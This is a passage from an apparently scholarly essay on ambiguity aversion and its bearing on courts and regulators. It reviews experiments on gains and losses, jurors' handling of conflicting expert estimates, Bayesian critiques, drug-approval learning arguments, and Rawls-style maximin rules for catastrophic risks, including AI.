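The way experimenters pay participants may also hide some ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for a few picked at random. A participant who bets on black in one question and on white in a matching one has in effect let a fair coin choose the colour, which removes the ambiguity. Binmore and colleagues ran a version without the easiest such hedge and again found only modest aversion. But Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimated that about half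 of the ambiguity-averse people in their experiment treated their choices as one combined problem. Such people can appear neutral to ambiguity even though they are averse to it.

Attitudes to ambiguity also vary widely outside the student laboratory. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2021), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, questioned a population sample six times about financial markets and climate change, and sorted people into four types of roughly similar size. One type came close to maximising expected utility. Two reacted too little to differences in likelihood; one of these was averse to ambiguity and the other sought it. The fourth made large errors. Individuals' attitudes were stable over time. A legal argument that people are averse to ambiguity is therefore true of only some people.

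### Unlikely losses

*Ambiguity aversion is the exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) used the same procedure to compare gains with losses, and likely events with unlikely ones. Each of the 501 participants received €20 and faced one type of bet. In the unlikely-loss version, participants chose between two bags of 100 coloured chips. One bag had exactly ten chips that would lose the participant €20 if drawn. The other contained up to ten colours in unknown proportions, and the participant lost €20 if the chip drawn was a colour they had picked before they knew what the experiment was about. Participants had no reason to think one colour more likely than another, so someone indifferent to ambiguity would regard the bags as equally bad.

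The experimenters then varied the probability in the known bag to find the level at which each person considered the two bags equally attractive. They classed people as close to neutral if that level was within 1.5 percentage points of 10% or, in the likelier bets, within 2.5 points of 50%.

| Bet | Chose the ambiguous bag | Close to neutral | Of the others, chose the ambiguous bag |
|---|---|---|---|
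| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 63% | 4 of 26 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 78% | 11 of 17 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 70% | 15 of 21 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 67% | 7 of 25 |

In the last row, the closest of the four to a catastrophe, most people chose the ambiguous bag, but two thirds were close to neutral and most of those with a clear preference avoided it. The overall majority suggests that people like ambiguity when a loss is unlikely, while the clear preferences suggest the opposite. The people who clearly avoided the ambiguous bag had a median figure of 15%, so they would accept a known 15% chance of losing €20 to avoid an ambiguous chance that they had no reason to put above 10%. The extra five percentage points add €1 to the expected loss.

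The two results are consistent because 39 of the 48 people in the near-neutral group chose the ambiguous bag. They seem to have preferred it slightly, but not enough to fall outside the neutral range. Of the 73 people who faced this bet, 18, or about one in four, clearly preferred the known bag and chose it. A jury of twelve people like these would include about three who were clearly averse to ambiguity.

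Accounts of the earlier literature conflict. According to Weisbach, ambiguity aversion disappears, or even reverses, when an event is unlikely or when it brings a loss. This is right for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses, but people are averse to ambiguity when a loss is unlikely. Kocher and colleagues, whose team includes an author of the review, draw from it a fourfold pattern in which people avoid ambiguity for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same pattern in two experiments that used movements in stock indices instead of urns. Kocher and colleagues found it only among people who were not close to ambiguity-neutral. They later published their paper as *Ambiguity aversion is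 not universal* (2018), a milder title that suits these results better.

However, a 10% chance of losing €20 is a poor model of a catastrophe. The probability is twenty times the higher estimate (0.5%) in the earlier example of a court with two experts, and the participants could lose no more than the experimenters had just given them. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, warn against extending results from moderately likely events to rare ones. In their own experiment, people gave very unlikely events too much weight, and gave an event more weight when it stood alone than when it was part of a larger one. A person can therefore fear an ambiguous one-in-a-thousand disaster because they treat all small probabilities as larger than they are, which better information about the probability would do little to correct.

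### Vague estimates and conflicting experts

A probability can be ambiguous because experts all give the same range or because they give different precise figures. For example, two experts might both say "between 1% and 3%", or one might say 1% and the other 3%. Maxmin expected utility would treat these cases alike if the set of plausible probabilities had the same lowest and highest values in both.

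The psychologist Michael Smithson, in *Conflict Aversion* (1999), found that people generally prefer two sources that agree on something vague to two equally believable sources that contradict each other, and that they think conflicting sources less credible. The preference was much weaker for bad outcomes than for good ones. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, also found that people process vague and conflicting information differently, and that they give extra weight to those who express certainty. This is a worry for courts, because an expert witness who hides doubts may gain influence over one who admits them.

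Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton, Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan tested the distinction on American insurers in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), asking them to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some insurers received a probability that experts agreed on, some received an agreed range, and others received precise estimates that conflicted. The insurers charged more under either kind of ambiguity than for a known risk. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they charged less.

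Higher premiums do not prove that insurers dislike ambiguity for its own sake. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a known, independent 2% chance of a claim. It expects 200 claims and will almost always get between 150 and 250. Now suppose the chance is the same for every house but could be either 1% or 3%, and the insurer thinks these equally likely. It still expects 200 claims on average, but it will get about 100 or about 300. Covering more houses does not cancel an error in the estimated probability, so the insurer must hold more money in reserve, and may charge more even if it follows Savage's postulates exactly. Knight's advice about pooling cases works only if the errors in those cases are independent, and here the same error affects every house.

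### Which of two studies people believe

In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) used probabilities much closer to those in environmental and safety cases. They recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine moving to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of a disease caused by pollution. Two studies gave different estimates of the risk in Area A, for example 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. The risk in Area B was known, and a computer changed it until the respondent found the two areas equally attractive.

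Someone who gave the studies equal weight would answer 175 cases per million, the midpoint of every pair of studies in the table. The last column shows the weight that each average answer implies for the higher study. For example, if the studies' estimates are 110 and 240, an average answer of 191 implies a weight of (191 − 110) / (240 − 110), or 62%.

| Studies, in the order shown | Said which study came later? | People | Median answer | Average answer | Weight on the higher study |
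|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, then 200 | No | 65 | 175 | 178 | 57% |
| 200, then 150 | No | 20 | 175 | 178 | 56% |
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 180 | 191 | 62% |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 175 | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 94 | 185 | 197 | 67% |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 74 | 175 | 159 | 38% |

Viscusi and colleagues conclude that people raise their assessment of a risk as studies of it diverge. But the median respondent stayed at or near the midpoint of the studies' estimates, and a minority with extreme answers moved the averages. When the survey showed an estimate of 110 first and 240 second, 13 of 58 people answered 240, as though the lower study did not exist. When the survey also said that the 240 study was the later one, 23 of 94 people answered 240.

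The order of the studies mattered more than the ambiguity. For the wide pair without dates, the average answer was 191 when the high study came second and 170 when it came first. The average of the two orders is about 181, only 3% above the midpoint. With dates, it is about 178. Later science is often better, so preferring a later study can be sensible, but the undated groups were told only that there were two studies. A jury that reacts this way might give an expert's estimate more weight merely because that expert testified last.

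Skew in the evidence also affected respondents' answers, independently of the range's width. In another version, about fatal lymph cancer, respondents learned that the studies averaged 130 cases per million. One group heard that the results ranged from 125 to 155, and the other heard 105 to 135, so both ranges were 30 wide. The second group's average answer was almost exactly 130, while the first group's was significantly higher. Viscusi and colleagues infer that fear of the worst case drives the reaction more than dislike of a wide range does.

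They call the reaction "ambiguous belief aversion", but their survey cannot show ambiguity aversion in the sense used here. A person who answers 240 may simply believe the second study, which is a single probability and violates none of Savage's postulates. Ellsberg's test catches people out by offering bets on both sides of the same event, and the survey has no counterpart to the second bet. In a later survey, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, made the assumption about beliefs explicit. If U is the value of being healthy, V the value of having cancer, S the person's own estimate of the ambiguous risk and R the known risk they consider equivalent, then

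(1 − S)U + SV = (1 − R)U + RV

and therefore R = S. On this assumption, however much a person fears cancer, the answer reveals only how likely they think it is. A dislike of ambiguity would break the equation, because R could then be higher than S.

The later survey also tested whether the source of an estimate matters. Respondents read two estimates of the cancer risk from air pollution, which could come from government scientists, from the polluting industry's scientists, or from one of each. They gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate whichever source it came from, particularly when the experts disagreed. Smokers did so less than non-smokers. Real estimates can diverge widely. Viscusi and colleagues cite a prominent British scientist's prediction that the human form of mad cow disease would kill between 500 and 500,000 consumers, a range that spans a factor of 1,000. In the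 1991 survey the higher estimate was never much more than twice the lower one, so the survey provides little guidance on how people respond to disagreements as large as those about AI.

The alarmist reaction may also depend on the subject. In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, Cameron (2002) gave students conflicting information about climate change. On average they did not overweight the more alarming forecast, although they showed considerable ambiguity aversion. In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, however, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) surveyed people about new risks and found that they would pay substantial amounts to reduce such a risk even if they were merely unsure whether it threatened them.

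### Judges and jurors

Judges are trained to set personal reactions aside, and to some extent they do. Viscusi (1999) surveyed almost 100 judges and found that they had the familiar biases in their beliefs about risk, but that for the most part these did not carry over into their attitudes to judicial decisions. The exceptions included ambiguity aversion, misinterpretation of negligence rules, and a tendency to overestimate, after an accident, how great the risk had been. Judges were particularly prone to systematic errors when a large loss had a small probability.

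In Viscusi (2001), almost 500 jury-eligible citizens considered a series of accidents. They also misapplied the negligence rules, and again erred most when the probability was low and the loss large. They made more mistakes than state judges in assessing damages, and were more prone to a "zero-risk mentality", a tendency to treat any remaining risk as unacceptable whatever it would cost to remove.

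"Error" here means a departure from the Hand formula. A precaution that removes a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 million loss prevents $10 million of expected harm, and so does one that removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. Under the formula, a defendant may therefore omit either precaution if it would cost $12 million. Someone who excuses the first omission and condemns the second has misapplied the formula, but a person who rejects expected value as the standard for catastrophes would not consider this a mistake.

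The jury-eligible citizens also penalised companies for weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, which is the comparison the Hand formula requires. A company that did the calculation, found the precaution too expensive and kept a record of it could therefore do worse before such jurors than one that never considered the risk. If companies expect this, they have a reason not to write down their estimates, which would leave courts with even less evidence about P.

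An accident distorts judgments most when the probability was disputed. If everyone knows that a machine fails once in 1,000 years of use, a failure says nothing new about the probability. But suppose one expert had put the yearly chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10, and a juror had trusted them equally. If the machine fails in its first year, Bayes' theorem raises the weight on the second expert from 50% to

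0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) = 99%.

The juror is right to think the machine was probably dangerous. But breach depends on what a reasonable defendant would have done before the failure, when the two estimates were equally credible. The juror could still reach the wrong verdict by using the 99% figure to judge what the defendant did then.

Viscusi's surveys show that judges and potential jurors have trouble with the combination that a catastrophe case would present. The surveys are weaker evidence of how such a case would end, because respondents answer short questions about hypothetical accidents, while a jury hears both sides' experts under cross-examination and then deliberates. Deliberation might correct a few alarmed jurors, or those jurors might persuade the rest.

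### Defendants deciding whether to plead guilty

Ambiguity aversion could also affect plea bargaining. Uzi Segal and Alex Stein argue in *Ambiguity Aversion and the Criminal Process* (2006) that it gives prosecutors an advantage. A prosecutor handles many cases and cares about the overall conviction rate, so a general estimate of the chance of conviction is good enough. A defendant has one trial and does not know how far the general estimate applies to it. A defendant who is averse to ambiguity acts as though conviction were more likely than that estimate.

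Suppose juries convict in 60% of similar cases and the sentence would be ten years. The prosecutor expects a trial to produce six years on average. A defendant who thinks the chance of conviction in this case could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and who follows maxmin expected utility, uses the 80% figure and treats a trial as equivalent to eight years in prison. The defendant would therefore accept a plea bargain of seven years, one more than the average result of a trial.

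The argument depends on defendants being averse to ambiguity about losses, and the experiments give that premise limited support. A 60% chance of conviction is close to the 50% chance of loss that Kocher and colleagues tested. They found that 78% of people were close to neutral and that most of the rest preferred the ambiguous option. A defendant with that preference would hope that this jury is more lenient than most and hold out for a better offer. Participants could lose at most €20, so defendants facing prison may react differently. But the fourfold pattern suggests that ambiguity aversion is more likely in people facing a remote chance of disaster than in those facing a probable conviction.

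## Arguments that courts and agencies should treat ambiguity aversion as an error

Viscusi found ambiguity aversion among judges in his surveys. Several Bayesian economists think judges and regulators should treat it as an error. Bayesians hold that a rational person gives every uncertain event a single probability, revises it by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

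Ellsberg asked thoughtful people to reconsider their choices, and he took it seriously that many kept them. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) used the same method to argue against him, asking whether a reflective person would still accept ambiguity aversion after seeing its other consequences.

### Updating and free information

One difficulty with maxmin expected utility is that someone who follows it may not learn from evidence. Suppose the weighted coin, whose chance of heads lies between 40% and 60%, lands heads in 598 of 1,000 tosses. A Bayesian who began by treating every value in that range as equally likely now thinks the chance is close to 60% and bets on heads. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility may have only a list of possible values, with no weights on them. Bayes' theorem shifts weight from some values to others, so it changes nothing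 here, and 40% stays on the list.

To learn from the tosses, this bettor needs an extra rule for discarding values. The rule Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1993 keeps only the probabilities that make the evidence most likely. It works well for the 1,000 tosses, but after a single toss that lands heads it would discard every value except 60%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the literature lacks a useful notion of updating, and that its "beliefs" are therefore not beliefs as economists normally understand them.

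Ambiguity aversion can also lead people to refuse free information. In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, someone who follows maxmin expected utility prefers bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow, to bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow. The lowest expected value is $67 for bet IV and $33 for bet III.

Now suppose the organiser draws the ball and offers to say whether it is yellow before the person chooses. If it is yellow, both bets pay. If it isn't, III pays on red and IV pays on black. With 30 red balls and b black ones in the urn, the chance of red is then 30/(30 + b), which is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the person would choose III. Hearing the information therefore gives them the results of bet III whichever ball is drawn, so beforehand they would pay up to $33 not to hear it. A Bayesian would never pay to avoid the information, because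 they could ignore it and do as well as before.

The person could avoid the problem by deciding in advance to stick with IV. But then, after learning that the ball is not yellow, they would be betting on black, although they would bet on red if they had started with bets I and II. The only difference between the two cases is a prize on yellow that they can no longer win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to such behaviour, which they compare to letting sunk costs affect a decision.

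*Economics and Philosophy* published their critique in 2009 with several replies. In one reply, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi argued that information keeps its value under ambiguity, but people may also value committing to a plan. Someone who refuses free information expects it to make them abandon a plan they now prefer, and values keeping to the plan more than the information. People who keep no sweets in the house make a similar trade-off, and we don't usually call them irrational.

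This makes the refusal understandable in private life, but it does less to justify the same refusal by a court. A judge is not allowed to decide on a verdict before the trial and then refuse to hear reliable evidence because it might change that verdict.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposes that people facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. He thinks robust choices depend on context and can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. Under minimax regret, for example, adding an option can change the choice between two others. A defendant might reasonably complain about a verdict that depended on whether such an option was available.

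### Whether one probability can be justified

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler replied by challenging the Bayesian standard itself in *Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They think a rational person needs good reasons for their beliefs as well as consistent ones. Someone without enough information can only pick a probability arbitrarily, and it may be more rational to admit not knowing the probability than to pretend to know it.

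The two judges applied the principle of insufficient reason to the same pair of experts and reached opposite verdicts. Even if both obeyed all of Savage's postulates, neither could give the losing party a good reason for the choice that decided the case.

Judges have to give reasons in public, so this reply is stronger in court than in betting. But it doesn't show that a set of probabilities is easier to justify than a single probability, because a judge who uses maxmin expected utility has to justify the limits of the set.

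### Officials who decide for other people

In *A Bayesian Framework for the Precautionary Principle*, Al-Najjar (2015) extends the criticism to public policy. He argues that a rational policy process must be Bayesian, because otherwise it can produce absurd recommendations, such as policies that depend on sunk costs or suppress free information. Weisbach reports that Al-Najjar also bases an argument on the fact that government officials act on behalf of citizens. If ambiguity aversion is one of the many mistakes people make about uncertainty, citizens should not want officials to copy it, just as clients would not want an accountant to copy their arithmetic mistakes.

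An agency that acts on ambiguity aversion gives up more when it makes many similar decisions. Suppose it may bet on heads or tails for each of 1,000 coins, which are weighted differently in ways it doesn't know. Each bet costs $50 and pays $110 if it wins. If the agency picks each side by tossing a fair coin, it has a 50% chance of winning each bet, however the other coins are weighted. It can expect to gain $5,000 overall, with less than a 1% chance of losing money. An agency that applied maxmin expected utility to one coin at a time, without considering the fair coin, would decline every bet and gain nothing.

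A similar error can cause avoidable deaths. Suppose an agency can remove only one of two hazards. One kills 10 people a year. The other kills either 2 or 14, and the evidence for each figure is equally good, so it kills 8 on average. Under maxmin expected utility, the agency removes the ambiguous hazard because leaving it in place might kill 14 people a year. This choice causes two extra deaths a year on average. If the agency makes 100 such choices about unrelated hazards, it can expect about 200 extra deaths a year. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* warns that policies driven by reactions to ambiguous risks can misallocate regulatory resources in this way.

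The agency argument assumes that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, but Ellsberg doubted this. If citizens would keep the preference after careful thought, an official who ignores it is replacing their values with his own. However, the experiments suggest that only a minority of people are clearly averse to ambiguity. If so, an official who acted on the aversion would impose that minority's preference on everyone else.

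In *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, Randall defends cautious officials on other grounds, arguing that the public has good reasons to want health and safety regulators to remain averse to the risks that treatments pose to individuals, instead of maximising expected value. One possible reason is that a higher average survival rate does not compensate a patient whom the treatment kills. This reason would also justify caution about known risks, so it does not require a special aversion to ambiguity.

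The examples with 1,000 coins and 100 hazards also depend on errors cancelling out. An agency making one decision about one catastrophe cannot rely on this. It may still have good reason to use its best estimate, but the long-run record of that policy is a weaker reason to do so.

### Two draws from the same urn

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn experiments by mistake, applying habits that serve them well when someone else can manipulate the odds. A stranger who offers a bet on a hidden card may swap the card after hearing which colour you chose, so it is sensible to refuse the bet whichever colour you prefer. This habit misleads people in an honest experiment, but it is partly justified in litigation because each side decides which experts the court will hear. A Bayesian judge could allow for this by giving less weight to a witness whom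 one side had selected for an extreme opinion.

Al-Najjar offers another explanation, which Weisbach traces to work by Halevy and Feltkamp. Suppose the bettor draws twice from the same urn, putting the ball back after the first draw, and wins $100 for each red ball. Half the balls in the known urn are red. The share of red balls in the unknown urn is p, and the bettor thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

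The probability of drawing two reds from the unknown urn is p². To get a single figure, the bettor averages this over all values of p:

∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3

The same calculation with 1 − p gives a probability of 1/3 for two black balls, which leaves 1/3 for one ball of each colour.

| Result of two draws | Winnings | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reds | $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One of each | $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
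| Two blacks | $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both urns pay $100 on average, but the winnings from the unknown urn are more spread out, with a standard deviation of about $82 compared with $71 for the known urn. The spread is wider because both draws come from the same unknown mixture and so are more likely to match. Someone whose utility is the square root of their winnings would value the known urn at about $73 and the unknown one at about $65. The figures are the same for bets on black, so an ordinary risk-averse person would prefer the known urn for either colour without breaking any of Savage's postulates.

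Ellsberg's bets involved only one draw, in which both urns offer a 50% chance of $100 and therefore the same spread of outcomes. Al-Najjar answers that most of our experience resembles repeated draws, and that people carry the resulting habit into the laboratory. This is plausible for quick choices but less convincing for people who kept their choices after Ellsberg had explained the problem to them.

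Outside the laboratory, one mistaken probability often affects many exposures, as it did for the insurer of 10,000 houses. A regulator can account for the wider spread of possible losses through ordinary risk aversion, but a court using the Hand formula in its usual form would not, because the formula compares average costs.

Being Bayesian does not rule out precaution either. Al-Najjar calls it a common misconception that precautionary policies need a theory of ambiguity or pessimism, and he gives a model of when such policies may be justified. The possibility of learning before acting is enough in some cases. Suppose a new industrial process would bring a benefit of $10 million but might cause an irreversible loss of $1 billion. One expert puts the probability of the loss at 0.1% and another at 1.5%, and both are equally credible. The average is 0.8%, for an expected loss of $8 million,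 so going ahead is worth $2 million. Now suppose that a $1 million test would show which expert is right. If the company runs the test and goes ahead only if the lower estimate is correct, the expected value is

½ × ($10 million − $1 million) − $1 million = $3.5 million.

The company should therefore test first, even though going ahead at once looks worthwhile on average. Omitting the test is also a breach under the Hand formula, because the burden of the precaution is less than the expected harm it prevents. The burden is $6 million, which combines the $1 million cost of the test with a 50% chance of giving up the $10 million benefit. The expected harm is half of $15 million, or $7.5 million.

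### Drug approval and the value of learning

The most detailed application of the Bayesian case concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that it worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about keeping beneficial ones from patients, partly because it wants to avoid blame. They describe the bias with a formula for the value of taking a drug:

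s + i − wr

Here s is the patient's chance of survival without the drug, i is the increase from its benefits, r is the reduction from its side effects, and w is the weight on deaths that the drug causes. If w is 1.5, a patient would barely accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving them and a 10% chance of killing them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour a w of 1, which maximises the chance of staying alive. If a drug would save 14% of patients and kill 10%, a regulator using a w of 1.5 would reject it, and 400 more people would die among every 10,000 who could have taken it.

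This bias differs from ambiguity aversion, because the regulator in the example would reject the drug even if trials had measured both probabilities exactly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the FDA is also strongly averse to ambiguous risks, but much of their evidence about delays fits either explanation. For example, the United States approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had. They also report that the median time for a standard review fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 months in 2003. The agency mostly tolerates "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not assessed. About half of all use of anticancer chemotherapy drugs is off-label.

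More surprisingly, they claim that regulators should prefer ambiguity when patients can learn from experience. Doctors often learn more about a drug after its approval. Of 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later acquired a "black-box" warning of serious or life-threatening effects, and companies withdrew 16.

Weisbach illustrates the argument with the example of a patient who must take a drug at least twice. One drug has a known success rate of 50%, so using it twice produces one success on average. The other has an unknown success rate. Suppose the patient thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and will switch to the known drug if the unknown one fails.

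- The unknown drug has a 1/2 chance of working the first time. If it works, Bayes' theorem raises its expected success rate to 2/3, so the patient uses it again and gets 1 + 2/3 successes on average.
- If it fails, its expected success rate falls to 1/3. The patient switches to the known drug and gets 1/2 a success on average.

The total is

½ × (1 + 2/3) + ½ × ½ = 13/12, or about 1.083.

Without the switch, the unknown drug would also bring exactly one success, so the gain comes entirely from the ability to switch. The gain grows with more uses. Over a very long series, a patient who learns efficiently will succeed almost 62.5% of the time on average, because they can keep the unknown drug if its success rate is above 50% and abandon it if not.

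Randall replies that the value of ambiguity here comes mostly from differences between patients. Suppose that drug A always works for half the population and drug B always works for the other half. Each drug's success rate is known to be 50%, but an individual patient doesn't know which drug will work for them. A patient who starts with one and switches if it fails will average 1.5 successes in two uses. This is a reason to offer a choice of drugs, but as Randall points out, it does not justify approving drugs that are generally riskier.

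Learning can also help agencies that do not use expected values. Weisbach describes Manski's proposal, derived from minimax regret, that agencies approve a random selection of otherwise identical applications, compare the results and adjust the policy.

### When the first failure is irreversible

A patient can try another drug only if the first failure does not kill them. If a failure is fatal, the result depends on who would use the drug next. If the two uses are for different patients, the second can still switch drugs after the first dies, so the expected number of successes remains 1.083. The first patient loses nothing by taking the unknown drug, because the chance of success is 50% with either one.

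Now suppose the same patient needs both doses. The known drug averages ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75 successes, and the unknown one averages ½ + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. The unknown drug is still better, although its advantage no longer comes from switching. The chance of surviving both doses is 1/3 with the unknown drug and 1/4 with the known one, as in the example with two draws from an urn.

This advantage almost disappears for rare catastrophes. Suppose two technologies could each cause an irreversible disaster. The first has a known 1% chance of doing so each year. The second has a yearly chance of either 0% or 2%, both equally credible. Over two years, the chance of disaster is 1.99% for the first and 1.98% for the second. A safe year lowers the probability that the 2% figure is correct only from 50% to about 49.5%, and if a disaster showed that it was correct, the regulator would learn this too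 late. A Bayesian would regard the two technologies as practically equivalent. A regulator therefore has almost no reason to prefer the ambiguous one for the sake of learning, though this doesn't weaken the Bayesian case for using the average estimate.

Randall finds the same pattern in a different setting. He describes a person who is paid by the step to walk blindfolded towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Each safe step shows that the edge is further away than it might have been, so it can be worth taking more than one. He finds that where crossing a threshold brings a penalty, the chance to learn can justify riskier choices, though the ambiguity itself is never a reason to make them. The effect of learning shrinks as the penalty grows, and eventually disappears.

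He also points out that Viscusi and Zeckhauser compare risks of the same expected size, which requires knowing the expected size of an ambiguous risk. In the drug example, it can be calculated by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. But when two experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, a court has no such assumption that both sides would accept.

Limited trials let regulators learn while failures are still small. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) recommends regulatory "sandboxes" for AI, in which companies test a system for a limited time on a limited part of society, so that regulators can learn more about the expected costs before deciding whether to restrict it. Such trials work best for fairly common failures. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about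 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

### Showing the spread of results

When no test can settle the probability, an adviser can show decision-makers how far the estimates disagree. Brock and Durlauf (2015), in *On Sturdy Policy Evaluation*, stress the role of judgment in evaluating policies under uncertainty. As Weisbach describes their proposal, analysts with informed views about how likely each model is to be right should use those probabilities to weight the models' results and average them. Analysts without such views should draw a "value dispersion plot", a chart of what a policy would achieve under each model, with every model given equal weight. Brock and Durlauf reject both maxmin expected utility and minimax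 regret because they consider it irrational to violate the sure-thing principle. They prefer the plot because it does not imply more knowledge than the analysts have and does not build in a decision rule.

Suppose five experts assess a $10 million precaution against a $10 billion loss. They estimate that it would reduce the probability of the loss by 0.005%, 0.02%, 0.08%, 0.3% and 0.5%. Subtracting the cost from the expected harm prevented gives net results of −$9.5 million, −$8 million, −$2 million, $20 million and $40 million. A plot of these figures would show that the precaution loses money on three of the five estimates, but that the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. Jurors would learn more from the plot than from the average, a gain of $8.1 million, or from the highest figure alone.

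The plot can mislead if several experts rely on the same model, since equal weights would then count that model several times. Its readers also still have to make the decision. An agency head can weigh the spread of estimates against other aims and explain the result, but a jury has to say whether the developer breached its duty. In this example, a juror who counts the experts on each side would say no, and one who averages their estimates would say yes.

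## Arguments for worst-case rules in regulation, and their limits

The Bayesian critics want officials to average the available estimates, however poor they are. Several philosophers and lawyers reply that some estimates are too poor to act on, and that an official who faces a possible disaster should then look mainly at the worst outcomes. They defend maximin, or a milder rule, only under particular conditions, and most of the argument is about how often those conditions hold and the drawbacks of caution.

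### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would attend to the worst place they might get. He did not think this was a sensible way to make most choices. As Sunstein quotes him, maximin is "a rule of thumb" for situations with three features:

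- The person choosing cannot give the outcomes probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The person cares very little, if at all, about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Rawls thought that these features worked best together, and that maximin was most clearly justified when all three held to the highest degree. Sunstein compares such a case to a gamble in which you can lose but cannot win anything worth having.

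In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, used the three conditions to sharpen the precautionary principle. Under the principle's general form, uncertainty about a danger does not excuse a government for doing nothing about it. Farber (2012) explains in *Uncertainty* that the European Union favours the principle, while critics find it too vague to guide a decision. Under Gardiner's more definite version, governments should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold.

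Sunstein illustrates maximin with two options whose odds are unknown. Option A brings either $100 or a gunshot wound, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose B, and most people would probably agree, because an extra $50 matters so little compared with the chance of being shot. But Sunstein observes that A might be better if it were known to have a 99.99999% chance of bringing the $100 and B had an equally high chance of bringing the slap, even though A would carry a one-in-ten-million chance of a gunshot wound.

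Gardiner argued that climate change meets all three conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the harm could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. The claim about cost is the weak point, because Rawls required that people care little about what they give up, and they may care a lot about an expense that the economy can manage. Sunstein expects that a full maximin policy on climate would make energy much more expensive and increase unemployment and poverty.

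### Which threats count

Gardiner also required the threat to be "realistic", so that only credible dangers count. Without this limit, a regulator who followed maximin might have to ban a new toothpaste because someone had imagined a way it could cause human extinction.

Limiting a worst-case rule to realistic threats still requires judgments about probability, however. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has in effect assigned it a very low probability. A threshold also means that a small piece of evidence can change the agency's decision completely. If an agency counts a threat as realistic when its probability is at least one in a million, evidence that moves the estimate from just below that line to just above it would take the agency from ignoring the threat to letting it decide the whole matter. Industry and its opponents would then argue over the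 threshold, much as litigants under maxmin expected utility would argue over which expert's estimate belongs in the set of estimates considered.

Jon Elster's 1983 version replaces Rawls's second condition with one that is easier to check. He applies maximin when the options have the same best outcome, so choosing the option with the better worst case does not lower the best possible outcome. He wrote that under uncertainty it is then rational to act "as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen".

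The form of alpha-maxmin that uses outcomes instead of expected values supports him. If two options share the best outcome b and have worst outcomes w₁ and w₂, the difference between their values is

[αw₁ + (1 − α)b] − [αw₂ + (1 − α)b] = α(w₁ − w₂)

The option with the better worst outcome therefore ranks higher at every α above zero, so even a very optimistic official should choose it. But both rules leave out every outcome between the best and the worst, so they could rank a power source with a slightly better worst case higher even if it would kill many more people in an ordinary year.

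Judging that two options have equally good best outcomes also takes some foresight. Elster applied his argument to nuclear power and dismissed solar, wind and water power as "interesting side options". Sunstein, who thinks Elster's logic has held up better than his application of it, asks what probability judgment was implicit in that phrase.

### Objections to maximin

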